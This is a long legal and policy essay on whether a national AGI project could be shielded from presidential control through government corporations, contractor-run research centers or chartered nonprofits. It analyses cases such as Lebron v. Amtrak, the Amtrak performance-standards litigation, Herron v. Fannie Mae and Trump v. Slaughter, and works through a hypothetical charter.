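# Government corporations, federal research centers and chartered nonprofits as shields for a national AGI project

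## What is a shielded AGI project, and what legal forms could it take?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A national AGI project would be a federally funded or federally owned effort to build and run such AI. The United States has no such project, though several people and public bodies have proposed one. If Congress created one, the President would be in charge of it by default, because Article II of the Constitution gives the President the executive power (the power to carry out federal law).

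A shield is a legal arrangement that stops the President from directing an organization or replacing its leaders at will. Congress has often placed public work at a distance from the White House, in corporations, contractor-run research centers and nonprofits, for reasons including commercial flexibility and political independence. A shielded AGI project would use one of those forms, mainly for the independence.

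### Why people disagree about the President's role

The argument for distance starts with who chooses the values and instructions that the first AGI follows. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats the project's governing board as the most obvious candidate. But a President who could replace the board whenever it refused an order would in practice make the choice instead. Presidents have so far needed the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse, and a capable AI that does what its owner wants would make much of that cooperation unnecessary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists a higher risk of AI-enabled dictatorship as a disadvantage of a project run by the United States alone. Its draft treaty would bar the builders from making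 the AI loyal to any single country or person.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that rivalry with other states could distort a project's view of its own risks, and that organizations tend to favor people with less cautious safety estimates. On this view, someone with technical knowledge needs the power to refuse the next training run without losing their job.

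People who want the President in command can start from the same premise, that AGI would be enormously powerful, and draw the opposite conclusion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that centralizing development may be crucial to preserving the government's control of society and the state's monopoly on violence. If AGI is that kind of instrument, a board of experts with long terms seems an odd choice to control it. Voters can remove a President or the President's party over a disaster, but they have no comparable way to punish an unelected director, and a rule that protects a brave director also protects a reckless or captured one. A board that has to meet and vote is also poorly suited to the speed of a military crisis.

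Much of the dispute is about whether a President is more likely to abuse the project than a board is to become unaccountable. The two positions can be combined. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board with binding powers but would still let the President alone order an immediate halt to training, because the White House may be the first to learn of a diplomatic emergency. It is easier to give a President the power to stop than the power to launch, though anyone who believes the country is in a race will see risks in a halt too.

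### Where things stand in December 2026

Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, own the strongest models. The *AGI Memo* (2025) from SCSP, an American think tank on technology competition, reported that in January 2025 the United States had no explicitly named national AGI program, while China had at least two. Federal activity has since grown, for instance through the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to science, but it has developed around the private laboratories and has not replaced them.

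None of the announced tasks of the newest federal body, the "Super Intelligence Force," involves building a model. President Trump announced the Force on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a task force that will coordinate federal work on AI and reach out to companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others. It reports to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Days earlier, Trump had said that the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent also belong to the Force, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

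The task force includes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who leads it jointly with Clayton, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Congress set up the commission in 1914 as a body at some distance from the President, but its chairman now sits on a task force that reports to the President's chief of staff.

Public ownership of AI companies, a separate idea, also gained ground during 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund that gives Americans voting rights and board representation, Fortune (2026) reported on June 3. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, replied that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Hours later, Trump in effect endorsed the premise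 of public ownership, Fortune (2026) reported on June 5. The same article cited a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, the Cato Institute urges Congress to reject any government stakes in AI companies. By contrast, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the technology out of the hands of "oligarchs".

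Owning shares in a company gives the government less control than running its own project, because a shareholder elects directors but must rely on them to act. But if the President can remove at will the official who votes the government's shares, the President has a say in who runs the company, which is a milder form of the problem a shield is meant to solve.

### How a President controls a public body

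Presidents exercise control mainly through appointments, dismissals, orders, money and contracts. The rest of the law depends on terms used for appointments and dismissals.

The Appointments Clause of Article II governs the choice of "officers of the United States", who are, roughly, people in continuing federal positions with significant legal authority. A principal officer answers only to the President and needs Senate confirmation. An inferior officer works under the supervision of another officer below the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Privatization and the Constitution* (2017) explains that Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers, but no one else. The clause does not cover people below the rank of officer, including most federal employees, so Congress may have them hired however it likes.

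The Constitution provides for impeachment but otherwise leaves the dismissal of officials almost entirely to inference, which is why courts have fought over it for so long. Removal at will is the power to dismiss an official for any reason or none. For-cause protection allows dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty, and is meant to prevent dismissal over a policy disagreement. Under layered protection, only one protected official can dismiss another, so a President who wants the lower official gone must first find grounds against the higher one. The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Trump v. Slaughter, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, bears directly on all such rules.

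For a project meant to last, the President's power to dismiss officials matters more than the power to appoint them. An appointee may drift away from the President who chose them, and an official inherited by a later President may never have been close to that President. The prospect of losing the job keeps both obedient. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in Bowsher v. Synar (1986), treating the power to remove an officer as the power to control that officer. If the President can't dismiss an official, a presidential order is close to a request, at least where the statute leaves the decision to the official.

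Control through money and contracts is slower than the other means, but it reaches bodies that they do not. Congress appropriates funds, but the President proposes the budget, can veto spending bills, and oversees the office that releases the money to agencies in installments. Agencies under the President also write, renew and end contracts. A delayed payment could harm a project that needs vast computing power and a steady supply of chips as much as dismissing its director would.

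### Five legal forms

An office inside the executive branch would give an AGI project no distance from the President. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, was an Army program led by General Leslie Groves, who answered through the War Department to the President. An AGI office set up this way could start quickly, work in secret and draw on military authority, but the President could replace its head at any time.

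A government corporation is one that Congress creates by statute for public purposes and that the federal government wholly or partly owns or controls. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an electric utility that Congress created in 1933, is wholly owned. The President names its nine directors with the Senate's consent, and the directors choose the chief executive. A government corporation can sell a product, keep its revenue and operate under fewer of the rules that bind a department. Designers of shields are attracted to this form because it puts a board between the President and the person who runs daily operations.

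In a mixed-ownership corporation, private investors hold some of the stock. Amtrak, the passenger railroad, fits this description because the government holds its preferred shares and private companies hold common shares. Congress established it in 1970 as a for-profit corporation to take over passenger service from the private railroads. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President appoints a majority of its board with the Senate's consent. Mixed ownership would be attractive for an AGI project because it would bring in private capital, and perhaps the existing laboratories as shareholders.

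A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is further removed from the President. A federal agency pays for it, and a university, nonprofit or company runs it under contract. For example, the University of California operates Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the Department of Energy. The university's governing board appoints the director with the department's approval, and the scientists work for the university. The President appoints no one at the laboratory but can dismiss the Secretary of Energy, whose department is the other party to the contract.

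A chartered nonprofit is a nonprofit corporation that Congress creates or authorizes by statute and declares to be private. Congress authorized the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to public television and radio, and declared that it would not be a government agency. But under the statute, the President named its directors with the Senate's consent, as at the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress can therefore declare a corporation private and still have the government choose its leaders.

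### What the published proposals provide

The proposal closest to official policy is also the least specific. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body that Congress created, recommends first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and they wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders. The recommendation includes no legal form for the program, no limit on the President and no rule on dismissal. Since the contracts and the ratings would both come from the executive branch, it amounts to a program under presidential command.

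Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal comes closest to a shield inside a government project. An act of Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the authority to approve or forbid each training run at a new scale of computing power, and certain uses of a finished model inside the project. At fixed checkpoints, technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. The wider policy establishment would still decide strategy, such as whether to negotiate with an adversary after a pause. The President could stop a training run but could not restart one over the board's objection.

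So the shield would depend on whether the President could replace the board, and the chapter on the board has no rule about that. It recommends modeling the board on two nuclear safety bodies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statute allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving any such reason.

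International plans constrain a President in other ways. Earlier writers often modeled them on CERN, the European physics laboratory, or on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) instead proposes Intelsat, the organization that several Western governments and Japan founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed some allied votes for important decisions. Comsat, a company set up by federal statute, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. The President appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors.

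Forethought's 2026 plan develops this into a tentative "Intelsat for AGI" with a draft treaty. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and votes would follow equity. Eight other founding countries would share 15%, and the rest would go to other countries and investors. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the American representative could decide them alone. Major decisions, including the choice of contractor, the limits on what the AI is trained to value, and the release of a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States and its eight partners would have 67%, just over the two thirds required.

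The plan does not specify who instructs the American representative or who may dismiss that person. American presidents conduct foreign relations, so the President would probably do both. The allies' veto and several technical safeguards would limit the President's control. Half the computing power would sit outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model, and two thirds of them would be needed to unlock the whole. These constraints are real and would survive an adverse ruling in an American court, but they require a treaty that no government has signed.

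Another plan, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would split those companies in two. Research would be publicly managed, as at the national laboratories, and data centers would be run like water or electric utilities, under local or regional ownership. The plan relies on Congress for stricter oversight than the companies' investors have supplied. But Congress oversees a laboratory mostly through hearings, budgets and statutes, while day to day the national labs deal with departments whose heads the President can dismiss.

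Legislation would strengthen all of these plans, and a shield is impossible without it, but a President might not wait for Congress to act. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of scarce supplies, might allow a President to centralize AGI development without nationalizing any company. The extent of the act's authority is contested. If it does allow this, the project would begin under presidential control, and Congress would have to pass a law to remove it from that control, probably over a veto.

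### An example charter

A hypothetical statute makes the legal problems easier to see. Suppose Congress created an AGI corporation on these terms, the example charter:

- The corporation has nine directors.
- The President names five of them, with the Senate's consent, for seven-year terms, and may dismiss them only for cause.
- Universities and scientific academies name the other four.
- The board hires a chief executive and a safety officer, and may dismiss either of them only for cause.
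- The federal government funds the corporation.
- The corporation has authority to train and operate AI models.

Suppose the corporation has finished training a model and the President wants it in military use within the week, but the safety officer refuses to approve it. In an executive office, the President would tell the head of the office to overrule the refusal, and would replace the head if he or she declined. The example charter gives the safety officer layered protection. The President cannot dismiss the officer, the board can do so only for cause, and the President cannot dismiss directors for taking the officer's side.

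The seven-year terms also give the project some protection from presidential control. The first President to use the charter would fill all five seats at once. After that, if the terms were staggered evenly, a President would fill about three of the five in a four-year term, two short of a majority on a board of nine. A President who served eight years would fill all five. So even if every clause in the charter were valid, it would slow down a determined two-term President but not stop one.

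Whether the clauses are valid is much less certain. The four outside seats are an obvious weak point. If the directors are officers of the United States, universities and academies cannot appoint them, because the Appointments Clause gives that power only to the President, the courts and the heads of departments. If the corporation is truly private, the Appointments Clause does not apply and the outside appointments are allowed, but then Congress has given a private company a technology that may carry governmental power.

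## Does making the project a corporation take it out of the government?

Congress could try to settle the corporation's status by stating in the charter that the corporation is private. The law that created Amtrak included a statement of that kind, but the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government both times it had to decide the statement's effect, in a 1995 dispute about a billboard and a 2015 dispute about late trains.

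### The rejected billboard

In the early 1990s Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, wanted to show one in New York's Pennsylvania Station that attacked the Coors brewing family for supporting right-wing causes. Amtrak rejected it because it was political, and Lebron sued under the First Amendment. The amendment restrains the government but not private companies, so he had to persuade a court that Amtrak's refusal was a government act. The trial court agreed. The appeals court reversed because the statute declared Amtrak nongovernmental and the judges thought the government was not involved enough in Amtrak's decisions to be responsible for them.

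Eight of the nine justices sided with Lebron. In the majority opinion, *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, Scalia (1995) reviewed two centuries of federal corporations. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States in 1791, and the government took a minority of its shares. During the Depression and the world wars, the government set up wholly owned corporations such as the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to banks and businesses. By 1945 there were so many that Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act to supervise their finances. Courts, Congress and the public regarded these corporations as part of the government. In the 1960s Congress began declaring that certain new corporations, such as Comsat, were not federal agencies, and it did the same for Amtrak in 1970.

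Scalia drew what is now the Lebron test from this history. A corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. A special law is a statute about that particular corporation, unlike the general incorporation laws that anyone can use. Amtrak met all three conditions because Congress had passed a detailed act to keep passenger trains from disappearing, and the act let the President appoint most of the board.

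The sentence disclaiming government status still had some effect. Congress decides how far its own statutes reach, so it could exempt Amtrak from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. It could also take away Amtrak's immunity from lawsuits. But the First Amendment is part of the Constitution, so Congress cannot exempt a body from it by choosing a label. If it could, Scalia reasoned, any government could escape its most serious obligations by setting up a corporation. He gave the example of a state bringing back racially segregated trains through a state-owned Amtrak.

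Congress could exempt an AGI corporation by statute from federal pay scales and purchasing rules, which would help it considerably in hiring AI researchers and buying chips quickly. But the President's powers over appointment and dismissal come from the Constitution, so calling the project a corporation does not limit them.

Lebron gained little from the Supreme Court's ruling, which decided only that Amtrak had to obey the First Amendment. The appeals court later held that Amtrak could lawfully keep political advertising off that billboard.

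Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented alone, mostly on procedure. Lebron had told both lower courts that he was not arguing that Amtrak was a government body, and O'Connor (1995) thought it unfair to let him reverse himself after the Supreme Court had taken the case. She would have accepted his concession and examined only the decision to reject his display. In her view, a private company's act counts as the government's only if the government coerced or influenced it. Amtrak had inherited its advertising policy from the Pennsylvania Railroad, a private company, and a vice president for real estate had rejected the display without direction from the board. O'Connor argued that public funding alone did not make the decision the government's, citing an earlier case in which the Court treated a private school's dismissal of staff as private even though 90% to 99% of the school's budget came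 from public funds.

Her method would suit some designers of a shield, because a court that judged each decision separately could treat an AGI corporation's refusal to release a model as private even though the government paid for the model. But the majority's rule applies to the whole corporation, so everything Amtrak does is governmental, including its choice of posters.

### Late trains and the freight railroads

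The second case is closer to what an AGI corporation might do, because Amtrak was helping to write rules for other companies. Amtrak runs mostly on tracks that freight railroads own, and since 1973 federal law has given its trains preference over freight. Delays continued, and in 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, an agency in the Department of Transportation, to write performance standards together. If they could not agree, either could ask the Surface Transportation Board, the federal rail regulator, to appoint an arbitrator to make a binding decision.

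The 2010 standards required trains to be on time at least 80% to 95% of the time, depending on the route and year. Delays that a freight railroad was responsible for could not exceed 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles, and Amtrak's own conductors decided who was responsible. If a service's on-time rate fell below 80% for two consecutive quarters, the Surface Transportation Board could investigate and order a freight railroad to pay damages for failing to give Amtrak its preference.

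The Association of American Railroads sued on behalf of the freight companies and won in 2013 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The judges reasoned that Congress cannot give regulatory power to a private company, and that Congress had designated Amtrak as one.

The Supreme Court threw out that ruling without a dissent in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). Justice Anthony Kennedy held that the practical reality of federal control outweighs the statutory disclaimer. The Secretary of Transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and sat on its nine-member board. The President appointed seven other directors with the Senate's consent, and those eight chose the ninth, Amtrak's president. Congress limited the directors' salaries and required Amtrak to offer reduced fares to elderly and disabled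 passengers, keep a route between Louisiana and Florida, and buy American materials in purchases above $1 million. Amtrak reported to Congress every year, had an inspector general, and had received more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years.

Kennedy also mentioned that the executive branch believed the President could dismiss the appointed directors at will. The example charter instead gives its presidential directors for-cause protection, so a defender could argue that its corporation is less governmental than Amtrak. I don't expect that argument to succeed, because it would let Congress weaken the President's control and then use the weakness as proof that the President has no claim to control. Kennedy also listed many other facts and treated none of them as decisive.

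Two justices wrote separately, and both opinions raise problems for anyone drafting an AGI charter. Justice Samuel Alito joined Kennedy's opinion but set out what he thought followed from it. If Amtrak is part of the government, the people who run it should take an oath to support the Constitution and hold a commission from the President. The railroads had asserted that Amtrak's directors took no oath. Alito also doubted that the board could choose Amtrak's president, who sat on the board. He reasoned that those who head an agency must be principal officers, whom a board cannot appoint, and that every member of a voting board should be one because any member may cast the deciding vote. Even if Amtrak's president were an inferior officer, Alito was unsure that Amtrak was a "department" whose head could appoint one.

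Justice Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result. He objected that the Court measured the government's control over Amtrak without first identifying what kind of power Amtrak was using. In his view, making general rules for private conduct is legislative, so Congress must do it itself. He also thought that executive power belongs to the President, and that Congress may not give it to people outside the President's control. Under this approach, an AGI corporation could not write binding rules for private laboratories, whether it was public or private.

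### A corporation that competes with the companies it regulates

Amtrak's governmental status protected the standards from one objection but exposed them to others. When the case returned to the D.C. Circuit, the freight railroads conceded that Amtrak was governmental but argued that it still could not regulate them because it had a financial interest in the rules. In *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation*, Judge Janice Rogers Brown (2016) agreed, holding that the scheme violated the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to act fairly when it takes away liberty or property.

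Brown relied mainly on Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the rest. She read the case as chiefly about self-interest, though it can also be read as about private companies holding public power. Her reading allowed her to apply it to a government corporation. Congress had told Amtrak to maximize its revenues, and better access to the tracks would help it do that at the freight railroads' expense. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation described the ruling as the familiar reasoning against delegating power to private companies, presented as due process.

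Brown also ruled that the arbitrator's appointment was invalid. Someone who could impose final rules without review by a superior had to be a principal officer, and Congress had given the appointment to the Surface Transportation Board instead of the President. She left open a third question, whether a government corporation may regulate at all when the President appoints only part of its board. The example charter, with four outside directors, would raise that question again.

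The D.C. Circuit returned to the case in 2018 to decide how much of the law to strike down. Millett (2018), writing over a dissent by Judge David Tatel, identified the defect as Amtrak's power to impose standards on the freight railroads without a neutral government decision-maker in control. The court struck down only the arbitration clause. According to the opinion, no standard could then take effect without a neutral federal agency's approval (reprinted in Association of American Railroads, 2019). Amtrak could still propose and negotiate standards, but the Federal Railroad Administration could refuse them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again (Railway Age, *SCOTUS to AAR*).

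Suppose Congress added a clause to the example charter that let the corporation set safety standards for every large training run in the country. One argument for the clause is that the people building the most capable public model may understand the risks best. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would then be in the same position as the freight railroads, regulated by a competitor. Staying out of the chatbot market would not help the corporation much. Amtrak and the freight railroads do not compete for passengers, and Brown found it enough that they compete for track. An AGI corporation would compete with private laboratories for chips, electricity and researchers, and a strict limit on other training runs would leave more of all three for its own.

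A charter without a profit motive would improve the corporation's legal position. Brown relied on Amtrak's duty to maximize revenue, and she distinguished an earlier D.C. Circuit decision that tolerated a regulator who had only made up his mind in advance. An AGI corporation trying to be first for prestige or national security would fall somewhere between a regulator with fixed opinions and one that stands to make money. I know of no ruling on which it resembles more.

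The 2018 remedy offers a safer arrangement, in which the corporation could draft the standards and a separate agency could approve or reject them. But the Federal Railroad Administration is part of a department whose Secretary the President can dismiss. An AI regulator built on that model would restore some presidential influence by giving the President a veto over the corporation's rules, though a veto gives the President less power than the ability to write them.

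Standards would avoid the formal problem if they were truly voluntary. Alito thought Amtrak's standards were regulatory partly because a railroad that met them reduced its risk of paying damages. If Congress protected laboratories from lawsuits when they followed the corporation's advice, the advice would begin to look like a rule. Having one body build AGI and another regulate it would be simpler.

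### Control that is temporary

The Lebron test requires *permanent* authority over the board, and Fannie Mae shows why permanence matters. Fannie Mae buys home loans from banks, packages them as securities and guarantees payment to investors. It began as a government-owned body and became a private company in 1968. When it neared collapse in September 2008, the Federal Housing Finance Agency took it over as conservator, assuming the company's powers to restore it to health, and the Treasury promised money to keep it solvent.

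Caroline Herron was a consultant on a Treasury foreclosure-prevention program that Fannie Mae administered. She complained of waste, Fannie Mae ended her contract, and she sued, claiming among other things that the company had punished her for her speech. That claim could succeed only if Fannie Mae was part of the government. She had a substantial argument that it was, because a federal agency was running the company, with far-reaching powers over its future and no set end date.

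Sentelle (2017), in *Caroline Herron v. Fannie Mae, et al*, ruled against Herron because Fannie Mae met the first two conditions of the Lebron test but not the third, permanent government control. A conservator's task is to reorganize or rehabilitate a company or wind up its affairs, and Judge David Sentelle considered that purpose temporary even without a deadline. He also reasoned that the agency acting as conservator had taken Fannie Mae's place as a private company and had not turned the company into a government agency. Herron argued that the 2015 Amtrak decision had dropped the permanence requirement. Sentelle replied that the government's permanent control of Amtrak was already established by then, so the Supreme Court had no need to revisit the requirement.

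Lebron itself supports this reading. Scalia distinguished Amtrak's case from an earlier decision about Conrail, a freight railroad that Congress set up in the 1970s. Federal appointees could hold a majority on Conrail's board only while the company owed the government enough money. Scalia concluded that the government was acting as a creditor with Conrail and as a policymaker with Amtrak.

Still, "indefinite but temporary" is a strained description of a takeover that was nearly nine years old when Sentelle wrote, and he admitted that the opposing view had some appeal. One federal trial court adopted that view in *Sisti v. Federal Housing Finance Agency et al*, available on Justia. The conservatorship would end only if the agency's director decided to end it, and the government had the right to buy 79.9% of the common stock of both Fannie Mae and its sister company, Freddie Mac. The First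 Circuit later joined the D.C. Circuit in treating the two companies as private, according to WBK's *1st Circuit Holds Fannie and Freddie Are Not Government Actors*. The appeals courts have therefore agreed with Herron, though the Supreme Court has not reviewed the question.

Suppose a laboratory that had built AGI was close to failure or had lost control of its security, and Congress authorized a similar takeover, with an agency running the laboratory until the danger passed. Under Herron the laboratory would probably remain private, so its customers and contractors could not bring constitutional claims against it, and the Appointments Clause would not govern its executives.

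The President could still influence the company through the conservator, which is a federal agency even if the company is not. In Collins v. Yellen (2021), the Supreme Court held that the President may dismiss the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency at will. A temporary takeover could therefore free the laboratory from the government's constitutional duties while making it answer to someone the President can fire, which is the opposite of what the designers of a shield want.

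### Changing the example charter

Under its original terms, the example charter creates a government body. Congress would establish the corporation by special statute for a national purpose, and the President would appoint five of its nine directors. Their seven-year terms don't make the government's control temporary, because the authority to fill the seats never lapses. The for-cause rule doesn't matter either, because the Lebron test considers who appoints the directors and has no condition about who may dismiss them.

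The outside directors are then a serious problem. If the five presidential directors split three to two, the four from universities and academies decide the vote. By Alito's reasoning about deciding votes, each of the four would have to be a principal officer, so having a court or a department head appoint them instead would not be enough.

A drafter might respond by giving the President four seats and the outside institutions five. The government would then lack a majority, and the corporation would be private under Sentelle's reading of the test, which requires permanent government control. I think a lower court would probably agree, but the Supreme Court is harder to predict. Lebron established that a corporation meeting the three conditions is governmental, but it did not quite say that every other corporation is private, and Kennedy's list in 2015 included much more than control of the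 board. A corporation funded entirely by the federal government, with a mission set by Congress, would have many of the features on that list even if outside institutions held a majority of the seats.

Courts would also look at how the fifth seat was filled. If the Secretary of Energy automatically held a seat on the board, as the Secretary of Transportation does at Amtrak, federal officials would again have five votes. If the change did take the corporation out of the government, the corporation would be subject to the private nondelegation rule, under which a private body may hold governmental power only if a government agency supervises it.

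A company is even further from being part of the government when the government owns shares but appoints no directors. If a public fund held half of OpenAI's stock, with no votes and no board seats, OpenAI would stay private however valuable the stake became, because no special law created it and the government would not choose its directors. Chief Justice John Marshall applied the same idea in 1824, when he held that a bank does not gain a state's sovereign status just because the state buys its shares.

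Senator Sanders's proposed fund would be a harder case because its shares would carry votes. With a lasting majority of the votes, the government could elect most of the directors and would come close to meeting the third condition. A company incorporated under ordinary state law would still not meet the first, unless a court treated the statute that took the shares as founding the company again. If the government held only a minority of the seats, the company would look more like Comsat.

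### Constitutional duties and presidential control

If an AGI corporation is part of the government, people who deal with it gain rights against it. It could not cut off a university's access because a professor had criticized the President. It would owe due process to a company whose property it took. If its model refused to answer a user's political questions, the user could bring a claim like Lebron's, although Lebron's eventual defeat suggests the user might not win. Many people who want a shield would welcome these duties, because an AI run by an unaccountable board could mistreat citizens as easily as one run by a President.

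But the same status also subjects the corporation to Article II. Its leaders become officers, so the Constitution determines who can appoint them, and the President can claim the authority to supervise and dismiss them. Drafters would like the corporation to have the duties without the supervision, but they cannot separate the two, at least under the courts' current approach.

When the Supreme Court decided Lebron in 1995, a body could be fully governmental and still independent of the President. Justice Scalia's opinion compared Amtrak to the Federal Communications Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members served fixed terms at some distance from the President. He thought it mattered little, for his purposes, whether Amtrak's directors were less directly accountable than those commissioners. Lebron therefore doesn't by itself rule out using a corporation as a shield.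 It does subject the corporation to the law on when presidents can remove officials, which has since become much more favorable to presidents.

It is debatable whether a test designed for a free-speech claim should also decide questions about the structure of government. But the concern about evasion applies to both. If Congress could remove the President's authority over an agency by incorporating it, Article II would be as easy to avoid as the First Amendment would have been for Amtrak. Kennedy made a related point in 2015 when he extended Lebron from individual rights to the structure of government because the separation of powers also protects individuals, and Alito wrote more bluntly that "Liberty requires accountability."

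However, a mistake about whether a corporation is governmental has different consequences in free-speech and removal cases. When a court treats a corporation of doubtful status as governmental in a free-speech case, a citizen gains a right and the government loses some freedom to act. In a removal case, the same decision adds to one official's power. A broad definition of government is therefore cautious in free-speech cases but may be risky in removal cases, particularly for an institution that Congress designed to keep a dangerous technology out of one person's control.

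The Supreme Court sometimes gives the corporate form more weight. In deciding whether New Jersey's transit corporation shared the state's immunity from lawsuits, it treated incorporation as a key sign that the corporation was a separate legal person, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rules State-Created Corporations Are Not Always Entitled to Sovereign Immunity*. But immunity is a privilege, and a government can reasonably lose it by choosing to act through a separate company. It is harder to see why the same choice should free the government from a constitutional limit.

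Precedent also favors using the test, though less firmly than it may appear. Kennedy confined his holding to the constitutional issues in the railroads' case, which did not involve anyone's dismissal. Free Enterprise Fund (2010) was a removal case about a board that regulates auditors, but both sides agreed that the board was part of the government, so the justices did not have to decide whether it was. The clearest application of the test to a contested dismissal is in a footnote to an emergency order, the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace, et al. v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025).

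I expect the courts to keep using this test. Under a separate test for removal, a body could be governmental when a citizen sues it but private when the President gives it an order, and a Court concerned about accountability is unlikely to want that. The better objection is that the test settles only part of the question. Amtrak is part of the government, but nobody would say it executes federal law when it sells a sandwich. Even if a corporation is governmental, the parties can still dispute how much executive power its directors exercise, and so how far Congress may protect them from dismissal.

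## Can Congress protect the board of a government corporation from being fired?

Congress cannot protect directors appointed by the President from being fired if they exercise executive power. The Supreme Court established this rule on June 29, 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, which overruled the precedent behind most independent federal boards. The case concerned a regulatory commission, but directors of government corporations were already easy to dismiss. Franklin Roosevelt fired the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1938, and the courts upheld the firing.

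### The rule before 2026

The first major case was Myers v. United States (1926). An 1876 law required the President to get the Senate's consent before dismissing a postmaster, but in 1920 President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it. Myers sued for his lost pay, and the Supreme Court held the law invalid. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a President cannot carry out the laws alone and must therefore be free to choose subordinates and to dismiss those he can no longer answer for.

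Nine years later the Court made a large exception. Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term without giving a cause. Humphrey soon died, and the executor of his estate sued for back pay. In Humphrey's Executor v. United States (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the estate. They described the commission's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because it reported to Congress, advised courts and heard complaints about unfair competition. They held that Congress could give for-cause protection to officials who did such work. Congress later created dozens of boards on the same pattern.

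Starting in 2010, the Court refused to extend the exception to new arrangements. In Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2020), it struck down for-cause protection for the single director of a financial regulator. In Collins v. Yellen (2021), it did the same for the director of Fannie Mae's conservator and held that an agency's smaller size and narrower powers made no difference. Boards still seemed safe, and in Seila Law Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues had suggested that Congress could fix the defect by giving the regulator several members instead of one director. A board would therefore have been the sensible choice for an AGI charter drafted in 2021.

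In December 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) held that the President could fire members of two boards, one for labor disputes and one for civil service cases, because both exercised significant executive power. The judges thought that very little remained of Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress limit such firings, and that it might now cover only purely advisory bodies such as the Commission on Civil Rights.

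### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He named a new chair and the former chair resigned, leaving two members from each party. In March he fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act allows a president to fire commissioners only for cause, but Trump alleged none and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

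Slaughter, whom Trump had first nominated in 2018, sued to get her job back. Members of at least eight agencies brought similar suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A trial judge followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order, took the case before the appeals court had finished, and ruled for Trump 6–3.

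Roberts's majority opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began with the text of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and requires the President to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Most state governors of the 1780s could act only with the consent of a council, a model the framers knew and rejected. Alexander Hamilton described executive officers as the President's assistants or deputies. Roberts reasoned that assistants who could use the President's power against the President's wishes would in effect restore the council. He concluded that the President can remove executive officers at will because the Constitution creates a single chief executive, although no clause explicitly grants that power.

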